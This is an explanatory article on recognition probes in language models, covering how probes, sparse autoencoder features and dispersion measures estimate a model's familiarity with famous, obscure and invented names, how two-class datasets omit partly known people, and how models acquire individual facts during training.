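# Partly known people and famous-versus-invented recognition probes in language models

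## What recognition probes measure, and what it means to know a person in part

A recognition probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is familiar with a name. Researchers build these probes mainly to study why language models make up facts about people, and whether there is a warning sign inside the model before it starts to answer. They usually train the probe on the names of famous people and of people who are invented or completely unknown to the model. Many real people fall between these two groups because the model has learned only a few facts about them.

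The usual recognition experiment uses famous people, such as the basketball player LeBron James, and invented ones, such as a basketball player named Wilson Brown. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses both names as examples, and the chat model tested in it declined to answer a question about Brown. The usual experiment omits *partly known people*, about whom the model answers some factual questions correctly and others wrongly. An example would be a goalkeeper who spent a whole career in some country's second division and left behind a short encyclopedia article and a few match reports. The model might give the goalkeeper's profession correctly and then name the wrong city of birth in the same tone.

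### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are fragments drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer tends to keep common words whole and split names into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports that 87% of the names in a standard labelled collection took two or more tokens, with a median of three.

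The model then swaps each token for a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to each vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (usually called an MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. For token *i* at layer *l*:

h(*i*, *l*) = h(*i*, *l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

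The vector h(*i*, *l*) is the *hidden state* of that token at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model common in this research, each hidden state contains 2,304 numbers. The model has 26 layers, so a four-token name produces 104 hidden states, and researchers have to choose which of them to read.

Most researchers pick the last token of the name because attention only runs backwards, so the model has access to all of "Pietro Mennea" only at the final token, "nea". Geva and colleagues also checked what accumulates there by converting hidden states into vocabulary items and looking at the 50 that scored highest. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top items in one model included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across many subjects, close to half of the top 50 at the last name token were words from Wikipedia passages about that subject, a much higher share than at the other positions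 they compared. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues found that the last name token was important for recall in GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models, although attention contributes more than the MLP in the early layers of the Qwen-based models and less in those of the others.

Morand and colleagues tried to regenerate names from the hidden state at the last token of the name alone, and their best models reproduced at most 65% exactly. When one of those models also had access to the original sentence, it reached 93%, so the last token's hidden state does not always contain the entire name. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of four Polish models, warns that a rare made-up string can also produce odd activity at that position simply because it is rare, whatever the model knows. Brzezinka therefore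 takes the headline measurements at the last token of the whole question ("Who is X? Answer in one sentence."), several tokens after the name, although the separation there is slightly weaker. Studies measure at different token positions, and this alone may explain some of the difference between their scores.

### A linear probe, step by step

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without changing it.

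For names, the researcher starts with a list and gives each name a label *y*, 1 for known and 0 for unknown. The researcher puts every name into the same sentence, runs the model once per sentence, and saves the hidden state h at the chosen token and layer. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, with one weight for each number in h, and a single offset b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, adds b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

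p = σ(w·h + b)

Fitting means finding the w and b that make p high for the known names and low for the unknown ones. The standard method, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies to a different property, minimises the average of −[*y* log p + (1 − *y*) log(1 − p)] plus a penalty on large weights. The averaged term is largest for confident mistakes.

In a toy example where hidden states have only two numbers, let w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The probe's output, σ(w·h + b), is a *familiarity score*. For a celebrity with h = (2, −1), w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the score is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. For an invented name with h = (−1, 1), the sum is −2 and the score is about 0.12. For the goalkeeper, with h = (0.8, 0), the sum is 0.2 and the score is about 0.55.

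A score of 0.55 is the probe's estimate of the chance that a name came from the "known" group. The probe was trained only on labels of zero and one, so nothing in its training supports reading the score as "the model knows about half of what there is to know". A middling score could reflect a middling amount of knowledge, or it could mean that the model's hidden state for the goalkeeper doesn't closely resemble those of either group.

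The researcher has to test the probe on names that were not used to fit it. Brzezinka had 84 names per comparison and hidden states of 1,536 to 4,096 numbers. A probe with that many weights can sort almost any training list of 84 names perfectly, even one with random labels. The usual remedy is to split the names into five parts and score each part with a probe fitted on the other four.

Even a good result on fresh names shows less than it appears to. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's performance depends on the probe's dataset as well as on the model. Belinkov also stresses that a successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state without showing that the model uses it. To investigate whether the model uses it, researchers try *steering*, in which they add a chosen direction to the hidden states and check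 whether the model's answers change.

### How AUROC scores a probe

Most papers report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown name, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

Suppose three known names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three invented names score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The known name scores higher in eight of the nine known-invented pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the 0.4 rises to 0.51, the known name scores higher in all nine pairs. AUROC then becomes 1.0, even though the closest pair differs by only 0.01, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps between them.

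AUROC also doesn't depend on the scores of anyone outside the two groups. The goalkeeper is in none of the nine pairs, so AUROC is the same whether the goalkeeper's score is 0.05, 0.55 or 0.95. Brzezinka's probes separated famous from invented names at 0.99 to 1.00 in all four models, which is compatible with any of those scores for partly known people.

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, which raises the score expected by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. The top 5% of shuffles reached AUROCs of roughly 0.72 to 0.74 or more. With samples this small, a best-layer AUROC of 0.70 is weak evidence that the probe has found a real signal.

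### Four things that "the model knows this person" can mean

In the weakest form of recognition, the *string is familiar*. "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common in English text, so both names appear often in the model's training data even though there is no basketball player called Wilson Brown. This kind of familiarity can be surprisingly effective at separating real names from invented ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested a model with questions about real places and things and about obvious inventions such as the country of Norlandia. The size of the name's input vector, before any layer had run, distinguished real names from fake ones with 83% accuracy. That is information about text fragments, and it would be a stretch to call it knowledge that Norlandia doesn't exist.

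A stronger sense is that the model *recognises the person as real*. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a follow-up to the Polish study, Brzezinka (2026) warns that a model can register that someone exists without knowing any fact that would help it answer a question. String familiarity and recognition are hard to distinguish in practice. In the earlier study, Brzezinka's probes distinguished obscure real athletes from invented ones with scores of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models supposedly knew next to nothing about either group. The probes may have detected something about the invented strings, or some faint familiarity with the real names.

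Next, the model may be able to *recall some number of facts* about the person. This kind of knowledge is a matter of degree, and it is rarely complete even for very famous people. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked Pythia 12B, an open research model, 12 questions about George Washington, and it answered two thirds of them correctly. The probes separated Brzezinka's 42 famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in all four Polish models, but the models often failed to describe the same athletes reliably. From smallest to largest, the models gave a fully correct one-sentence description in all five tries for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes. The grading was harsh, since it could count a cut-off answer as wrong, but a more lenient rubric still gave only 6, 16, 24 and 33.

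Finally, the model may be able to *recall the particular fact that the user is asking for*. This is the sense that matters to the user, and the other three do not guarantee it. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measured how widely 36 models recognise thousands of people and products. Because a model may recognise someone through one fact and fail on another, they asked an open question and counted a person as recognised if the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed or copied from the question. By that standard, the goalkeeper's profession might not count if the question had already mentioned football.

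Their standard requires more than recognising a person as real but less than knowing a number of facts about them, so two papers can easily use the word "recognise" for different things. A model probably recognises the goalkeeper's name, recognises that the name belongs to a real person, and knows some of the facts, but can't give the birthplace.

### Exposure, familiarity score and fact count

The evidence on partly known people relates three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from letting one stand in for another.

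*Exposure* is how often a person, or a fact about the person, occurred in the model's training text. Researchers can rarely count it directly, so they commonly substitute *popularity*, an outside measure such as Wikipedia page views. This can mislead, because a person's page may have many readers even though few documents mention the person.

The *familiarity score* is the probe's output for a name. It depends on the model's hidden state, the token and layer the researcher chose, and the names used to train the probe, so two probes on the same model can give the same name different scores.

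The *fact count* is the number, or share, of a fixed set of questions about one person that the model answers correctly. It describes the model's output and depends on which questions are asked. Li and Shi kept a similar graded measure out of their main score because it penalises a model that knows a person through facts missing from the reference answer. Lucky guesses inflate the count, since a surname often gives away a nationality. Gottesman and Geva had about five or six questions per person on average, and with so few, one lucky guess raises the share by nearly 20 percentage points.

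Two questions about these quantities are open. The first is whether familiarity is *graded*, taking intermediate values that rise with exposure or knowledge, or *thresholded*, switching between two states at some level. Brzezinka asks whether familiarity is a bit or a quantity, and answering this requires people from the middle of the range and a test that can distinguish a gradual rise from a step. The second is whether the familiarity score tracks the fact count. Answering one question does not answer the other. A score could rise smoothly with exposure and still be a poor measure of how many facts the model has, for instance if it rose for someone whom thousands of documents mention in connection with a single event. A thresholded signal could separate people about whom the model has no facts from people about whom it has some, yet fail to distinguish the goalkeeper from LeBron James.

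## How two-class datasets sort people, and whom they leave out

A second-division goalkeeper would probably never appear in the "known" class of a recognition dataset, and might not appear in the dataset at all. Some researchers fill the "known" and "unknown" classes by questioning the model and sorting people by its answers. Others pick famous, obscure and invented names in advance and assume that the model recognizes only the famous ones.

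### Sorting people by the model's answers

Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's answers. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, along with a few attributes of each. Players had a birthplace, a birth date and the teams they had played for. Films had six attributes, including director and running time. Cities had a country, population, elevation and coordinates, and songs had an artist, album, year and genre.

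The researchers turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence, such as "The place of birth of the player Michael Jordan is", and had the model complete it. They checked the completion against Wikidata with fuzzy string matching, which accepts nearly identical strings so that variant spellings don't count as mistakes. This works better for names than for numbers, because a wrong year can closely match the right one, as "1968" matches "1963" in three of four characters.

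An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

The "known" class is therefore wider than "famous". If the model gets a film's director and genre right but misses the other four attributes, the film goes into the same class as one with all six right. Partly known entities with one correct answer are left out of both classes, while those with two or more are grouped with the entities that the model knows thoroughly.

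The labels also depend on the model. The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, so the same player could be labeled known for the larger model and discarded for the smaller one.

The unknown entities in this dataset are real, although the paper's illustrations use an invented player, Wilson Brown, who did not come from Wikidata. Leo Barnhorst is a more typical case, a player whom this rule classes as unknown to Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers asked the chat version of the model where Barnhorst was born, it answered Berlin.

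The paper's appendix lists starting pools of 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, or 34,734 entities in all. It does not list how many the rule kept or discarded, so the number of partly known entities left out is unknown.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels contain errors, since a model might guess an attribute of something it doesn't know, or fail on the chosen attributes while knowing others. They wanted only a reasonable separation between the classes. Guessing probably affects the "unknown" class more than the "known" class, because one lucky guess is enough to remove an entity from the unknown class but not to make it known. If a model infers a city's country from the spelling of its name and knows nothing else about it, the rule discards that city. The cities that stay in the unknown class are then disproportionately those whose attributes are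 hard to guess from their names.

### How large the missing middle could be

A small calculation shows how much the rule could remove. Take a song with four attributes and suppose that the model recalls each one with probability 0.25, independently of the others. The chances are:

- no correct answers: 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32
- exactly one: 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.42
- two or more: the remaining 0.26

If every song were like this, the researchers would discard the largest group. The model would also have exactly as much information about the "known" songs as about the "unknown" ones, and only chance would determine which label a song received.

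The share of entities that the rule discards depends on how real entities differ from each other. Suppose instead that the model recalls each attribute with probability 0.9 for half of the songs and 0.02 for the other half. The rule then discards only about 4% of the songs, and the two classes match the two kinds of song almost perfectly. A count of the discarded entities would therefore have helped show how many songs are partly known, since a share near 4% would suggest few and a share near 40% a great many.

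The number of attributes also affects the label, which makes a film easier to class as known than a basketball player. At the same recall probability of 0.25, a player with three attributes has a 16% chance of being classed as known, and a film with six has a 47% chance.

### What dropping the middle does to a correlation

Leaving out the middle makes the familiarity score look more closely related to knowledge than it is in the whole population. Suppose that the score and the model's knowledge both follow a normal distribution across people, and that they correlate at ρ = 0.50 (0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). A researcher now keeps only the tenth of people about whom the model knows most and the tenth about whom it knows least. Knowledge varies much more among these people than in the population: its variance is V = 3.25 times as large. The correlation among the people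 who remain is

r = ρ√V / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²V) = 0.50 × 1.80 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 3.25) ≈ 0.72

The researcher has only removed the people who were hard to rank with the score, which does not make the score a better measure of knowledge. Among the middle 80%, V is 0.44 and the same formula gives a correlation of 0.36.

AUROC rises in the same way. With a correlation of 0.50, the person the model knows more about gets the higher score in two thirds of random pairs from the whole population. When one person comes from the top tenth and the other from the bottom tenth, the share is about 92%.

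Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.99 between the top and bottom tenths requires a correlation of only about 0.70 in the whole population. A score with that correlation orders random pairs correctly about three quarters of the time. National celebrities and invented people are further apart than the top and bottom tenths of a population, so near-perfect separation between them is even weaker evidence of a high correlation across the population.

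### A score that counts activity and ignores strength

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a familiarity signal with sparse autoencoders rather than an ordinary probe, and this method removes a second kind of information. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few active *features*, drawn from a much larger set. Each feature has a direction and an activation, which is the amount of that direction in the hidden state. The autoencoders they used for Gemma set any activation below a learned threshold to exactly zero.

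For each feature, the researchers computed the fraction f of known entities on which the activation at the last name token was above zero, and the same fraction for unknown entities. The *separation score* for a known-entity feature is the difference:

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the first rate minus the second. For an unknown-entity feature, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate.

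Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 for the goalkeeper and 60 for LeBron James. Both values are above zero, so both people add the same amount to f, and the score doesn't reflect the difference between them. Suppose another feature has an activation of around 5 for every unknown person and around 50 for every known one. A cut-off at 20 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the feature's separation score is zero because it is active for everybody. Searching with this score favours features that are active for one group and inactive for the other, so the features it finds don't show that familiarity itself is thresholded.

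To find general features, the researchers calculated each feature's separation score for players, films, cities and songs, and judged the feature by its worst score of the four. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random text tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

As a check, the researchers ran the best features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The difference is in the expected direction, but in Gemma 2 2B neither feature was active on at least 41% of the titles, even though the features were chosen to act as switches. The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may also have occurred in the training data.

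### Sorting people in advance

Brzezinka's first study, from July 2026, sorts names before any model has answered a question. It tests four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these four domains has 42 famous entities, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, which makes 504 prompts per model. The famous entities include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the city of Warsaw and the composer Fryderyk Chopin. The obscure ones are lower-league athletes, small villages, and minor writers and performers. The invented names follow Polish naming patterns, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz".

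The goalkeeper would go into the obscure class here. The design treats the model's knowledge of that class as practically zero, even though the model might get the goalkeeper's profession right.

Besides a linear probe, Brzezinka tested two measures of *dispersion* that need no training. The idea is that a familiar name might produce strong activity in a few of an MLP's neurons, and an unfamiliar name weaker activity in many. If a(*i*) is the activity of neuron *i*, its share of the total is

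p(*i*) = a(*i*)² / Σ a(*j*)²

The sum of the squared shares, called the inverse participation ratio, is higher when activity is concentrated in fewer neurons. One divided by this sum gives the effective number of active neurons. If four neurons have equal shares, the sum is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one neuron has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the sum is 0.94 and the effective number is 1.06. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares.

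These are the results for athletes, with the better dispersion measure for each comparison. The last two columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes the model described correctly in all five tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Famous vs invented, probe AUROC | Famous vs invented, dispersion AUROC | Famous vs obscure real, dispersion AUROC | Obscure real vs invented, dispersion AUROC | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
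|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 | 33 |

The probe also separates famous from invented names almost perfectly in the other three domains (AUROC 0.988 to 1.000). These figures come from the best layer, but the probe still averages 0.977 to 0.993 for athletes when Brzezinka chooses the layer on one half of the names and measures AUROC on the other half. The dispersion results depend more on the researcher's choices. Brzezinka clipped extreme neuron activity at the 99th percentile, which gave the best results of the four settings tested on the smallest model.

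The smallest model is already at the ceiling, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity improves as models grow. In the follow-up study, Brzezinka says this ceiling may result from an easy comparison.

Separating obscure real athletes from invented ones is harder, with dispersion scores of 0.70 to 0.82. In three of the four models, obscure real athletes were easier to tell from famous ones than invented athletes were, the opposite of what one would expect if invented people were the least familiar. In the fourth model, the two results were practically equal. In all four models, the five answers about an invented athlete also agreed with each other slightly more, on average, than the five about an obscure real one. A possible reason is that an invented name modelled on "Lewandowski" resembles a famous one, while a real lower-league player can have any name. These results make it risky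 to treat invented names as the zero point of a familiarity scale.

The study accidentally tested what happens when people in the known class are not well known to the model. Brzezinka ran the same Polish names through two of Google's Gemma-4 models, which have no special focus on Polish. Under strict grading, one model described only 3 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in every try, and the other only 7. The probe's average AUROC for famous against invented entities fell to 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one. With dispersion, the drop was mostly among athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), where the famous names are often known mainly in Poland, while cities and writers stayed at 0.92 or above. Bielik's near-perfect results therefore depend partly on a list of celebrities that suits the model. On real names alone, however, the Gemma-4 probes still averaged 0.94 at both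 sizes for famous against obscure entities, so a model can carry information about fame even when most of its descriptions are wrong.

### The partly known people inside the famous class

The last two columns of the table show that many of the famous athletes are only partly known. When the small Bielik models failed on these athletes, they usually identified the person correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The lenient grading allowed cut-off answers and harmless omissions, but it required the right identity and sport and counted major invented achievements as errors.

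The number of people who count as known depends heavily on the criterion. For the largest model, the lenient count rises from 33 to 41 if three correct tries out of five are enough. All of these athletes are labeled "famous", and the probe was trained to give them the same score.

Brzezinka tested whether a model's internal signals could separate the famous athletes it described correctly from those it got wrong. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and criterion had at least eight athletes in each group. Across those eight, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern. The most evenly balanced combination (the smallest model, with 19 athletes correct and 23 wrong) scored 0.58, lower than the 0.68 from a run with shuffled labels. The highest score, 0.93, came from the largest model, but that combination had only nine athletes in the group the model got wrong.

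Dispersion did no better. In two of the eight combinations, its best layer was the model's first or second, which Brzezinka takes as a sign of noise. Brzezinka concludes that the study did not demonstrate a reliable signal for correctness, but does not claim to have ruled one out.

Agreement among five answers predicts correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, that comparison used all 126 athletes, and most of the wrong answers were about obscure or invented people, so it partly repeats the contrast between famous and unfamiliar names.

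Ferrando and colleagues also found correct and wrong answers hard to separate. They searched the hidden states just before the answer began for features that distinguished the two. The best feature in a small Gemma chat model reached an AUROC of 0.73, and it was different from those that marked known and unknown entities. The result covers only films, cities and songs, because the model declined almost every question about players.

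### What the spelling of an invented name gives away

Invented names differ from famous ones in ways other than familiarity, and a probe can learn those differences instead. The simplest difference is length, since famous names often need fewer tokens. In Brzezinka's first study, the famous athletes' names averaged 3.19 tokens in the two smaller models, and the invented names averaged 3.90. A classifier that only counts tokens would reach an AUROC of 0.68 on these names. In the two larger models, which use a different tokenizer, it would reach 0.61.

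Brzezinka matched the writers and musicians more closely, and token counts don't separate the real names from the invented ones in those groups (0.50 to 0.51). For cities, token counts reach 0.64 with one of the tokenizers, because a few large Polish cities are a single token and no invented name can be.

Length is only part of the problem, because dispersion still separates obscure real athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.74 in the smaller models, where their names have nearly the same number of tokens. Brzezinka treats the full range of 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much the look of a name could help separate famous from invented athletes. The limit is not strict, since famous names are shorter as well as more familiar, and obscure names lack the length cue in the smaller models.

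Using only real names is the best answer to the objection that probes may be detecting how invented names are spelled. Probes separated famous from obscure real athletes with scores of 0.998 to 1.000, which the spelling of invented names can't explain. But this test still compares only the two ends of the range of fame and leaves out the people in between.

In the follow-up study, Brzezinka measured the spelling shortcut directly by training classifiers only on counts of short letter sequences in the names, such as "wic" or "icz". The best of these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.786 at separating real from invented entities, while probes on the activity of the largest model in each of four families reached 0.859 to 0.934. Length and token counts alone gave at most 0.61, because Brzezinka had selected the invented names to match the real ones in length.

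The probes clearly do better than spelling alone, but the letters of a name get between two thirds and four fifths of the way from chance to the probes' results. Familiarity doesn't necessarily explain the remaining gap. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text can probably distinguish natural-looking names from unnatural ones much better than a classifier trained on a limited list of names, and a probe could use that information. Brzezinka reports that the study did not control for letter sequences or for how common the parts of each name are, so it can't fully rule out this shortcut.

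Ferrando and colleagues considered a related explanation, that their features simply detect how predictable a token is. They found correlations of 0.067 or less between the features' activity and token predictability on ordinary web text. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can't correlate strongly with anything measured over all tokens. If the feature were counted simply as on or off, and the tokens on which it was active were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would still be only about 0.08. The measured value for this feature was 0.067, so predictability may play a larger role than one would infer from the small correlation.

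Invented names can also fail when a model takes them for real people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of its synthetic names. The models it tested also reliably matched slightly misspelt names to the public figures they resembled. Ferrando and colleagues, however, gave "Michael Joordan" as an example of a name that activates their unknown-entity feature. A model can apparently detect that a name is odd and still work out who is meant, so a celebrity's misspelt name is a poor example of an unknown person's name. Some invented names may also belong to real people. Brzezinka screened the 168 names in the first study, but no search can cover every private individual.

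### Why researchers use two classes anyway

It makes sense to begin with the extremes because the labels there are much more reliable. In the example with four attributes, a song whose attributes the model recalls with probability 0.9 is labelled known more than 99% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a song with a recall probability of 0.02. Most labelling mistakes happen in between, where a single guess can change the label, so discarding entities with one correct answer removes many of the least certain labels. With invented names, researchers also don't have to decide which facts count as knowledge, because there are no facts to know.

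Extreme groups also make weak relationships easier to detect. If the familiarity score and knowledge had a correlation of 0.20 in the population, a researcher would need a random sample of about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual 5% significance level. Among the top and bottom tenths, the correlation rises to about 0.35, and roughly 65 people are enough. This helps when testing whether a signal exists. The inflated figure is misleading only when someone reads it as the strength of the relationship among people in general.

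Two-class data is also a reasonable way to find a direction in the hidden states, which researchers can then test elsewhere. In Brzezinka's first study, probes trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost as well on the other two groups, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. A probe that relied only on quirks of one list of names would not transfer this well, although the invented names in all three groups may share some quirks. Transfer between people and cities was sometimes much worse, falling to 0.64 for one probe trained on cities and tested on athletes. This was partly because the question asked "what is" for cities and "who is" for people. When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly, but probes trained on cities still did less well on writers (0.82 to 0.98).

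Steering with the features that Ferrando and colleagues found using two classes changed how often chat models declined to answer, so the features also had effects outside the dataset. A researcher can fit the probe on the two ends of the range, keep its weights fixed, and score the people in the middle whom the labelling rule left out. The follow-up form of Brzezinka's dataset makes a version of this possible by including real people and places from the whole range of popularity.

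## How a model comes to hold only some facts about a person

Every match report about a second-division goalkeeper names the club, but the birthplace may appear only in the encyclopedia article. A model trained on this text has many chances to learn the club and perhaps one to learn the birthplace. It can therefore know the goalkeeper only in part because it learned some facts fully and missed others entirely.

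### Learning one fact at a time

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) defines the time a model learns a fact as the first measured point in training after which its preference for the right answer stays above a fixed level. In three small, open Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, counts of short token sequences in the training text predicted these times before training began. By the end of training in the two smaller models, counts of three-token sequences had 2.7 to 4.9 times the weight of single-token counts. This suggests that how often an answer follows the right words matters more than how often it appears overall.

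The next table uses invented numbers to show how learning facts one by one affects the number of facts a model knows about a person. It lists how often a training text mentions each of six facts about three people. In this example, a model learns a fact if the number of mentions reaches some threshold, and learns nothing about it otherwise.

| Fact | Star | Goalkeeper | Amateur player |
|---|---|---|---|
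| Profession | 50,000 | 800 | 12 |
| Club | 40,000 | 400 | 8 |
| Nationality | 20,000 | 150 | 5 |
| Year of birth | 6,000 | 60 | 2 |
| Birthplace | 3,000 | 25 | 1 |
| First youth club | 250 | 4 | 0 |
| Fact count if the threshold is 100 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fact count if the threshold is 20 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Fact count if the threshold is 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The model either has a given fact or lacks it, but the number of facts it has varies from person to person. At a threshold of 100, the counts are 6, 3 and 0. With dozens of questions and thousands of people, the counts would take every value in between and look like a smooth scale.

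*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) tracked exposure to individual facts in about five billion tokens of Wikipedia text. It warns that there may be no clear yes-or-no definition of having learned a fact, because a model can sometimes work out an answer from other things it has read. Exposure is also hard to define. The study counts a mention whenever both halves of a fact occur in the same sentence, so a sentence about the goalkeeper playing an away match in their home town would count as a mention of their birthplace, even if the reporter didn't know the goalkeeper was born there.

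A single fact can also have parts that a model learns separately. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) describes a model that gave the ice hockey player Mikhail Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986, while the reference date was 11 May 1989. A strict grader would mark this wrong, although the model had evidently learned the day and month.

### Mentions of the person and mentions of the fact

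Much of the early evidence relied on how often a person or thing came up. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues related recall to the number of relevant training documents, and Mallen and colleagues found that models recall more facts about subjects with more Wikipedia page views. Mallen's group also built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that later studies reuse. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) compared an entity's search-engine hits with the probability that each of three models assigned to its name when the name was missing from a sentence. The rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.88, but they cover only recall of the name, not other facts about the entity.

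Counting mentions of a person overstates how often the model saw most facts about them. The goalkeeper's name might occur 800 times in the training text while the birthplace occurs 25 times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this overcounting may be why studies of natural text report much slower learning than experiments with planted facts.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone, and labelled every passage with the entities it mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They then compared several predictors of whether a model answers a PopQA question correctly. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views and the number of passages about the subject. The same was true of models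 trained on broader text. On questions whose subject and answer often occur together, the billion-parameter model was right 66% of the time, compared with 7.4% across all questions.

Even this count leaves a lot unexplained. Between two saved copies, the model learned about 8% of the facts that came up only one to ten times and forgot about 5% of those that came up more than 1,000 times. It also learned different types of fact at different stages of training, and its largest gains for countries came later than those for religions. For the most frequent facts, the passages behind wrong answers were more likely than those behind correct ones to use a pronoun or description instead of spelling out both names. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that 50 sentences beginning with "he" may teach a model less about the goalkeeper than 50 sentences with his full name.

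### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* planted invented facts in the training text of models with 360 million parameters and varied how often each fact appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Each fact could still have a threshold at which the model suddenly learns it, because this smooth curve is an average over many facts. If some facts needed 50 exposures and others 500, the average would rise gradually even if the model learned every fact in a single step.

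Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that the amount a model learns about people can jump suddenly as their biographies make up more of its training text. They mixed ordinary web text with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 30% of the training text, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about them. At 40%, it answered about 80% of the questions about them correctly.

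Longer training didn't remove the jump. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model saw each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still scored close to zero. The 360-million-parameter model had reached its plateau after 1,000 exposures, so no fixed number of mentions makes a model learn a fact. Model size and competition from the rest of the training text also matter.

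Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a problem of limited storage. Suppose that a fact takes up H bits and makes up a fraction f of the training examples. Storing it reduces the model's average prediction error by f × H, so each bit spent on the fact is worth f. The model could instead use that bit to predict web text better. If its error on web text falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α), an extra bit there is worth A·α·M^(−α−1). It pays to store the fact only when f is larger than this, which gives a threshold frequency of

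f(threshold) ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

When all the biographies appear equally often, they reach the threshold together and accuracy jumps. Facts about real people vary widely in frequency, and some are harder to learn than others, so Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in natural data but still to occur for individual facts.

They tested the formula on 10,000 biographies, split into 100 groups with different frequencies. The threshold was the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. It was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar trend on PopQA within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using page views instead of frequency.

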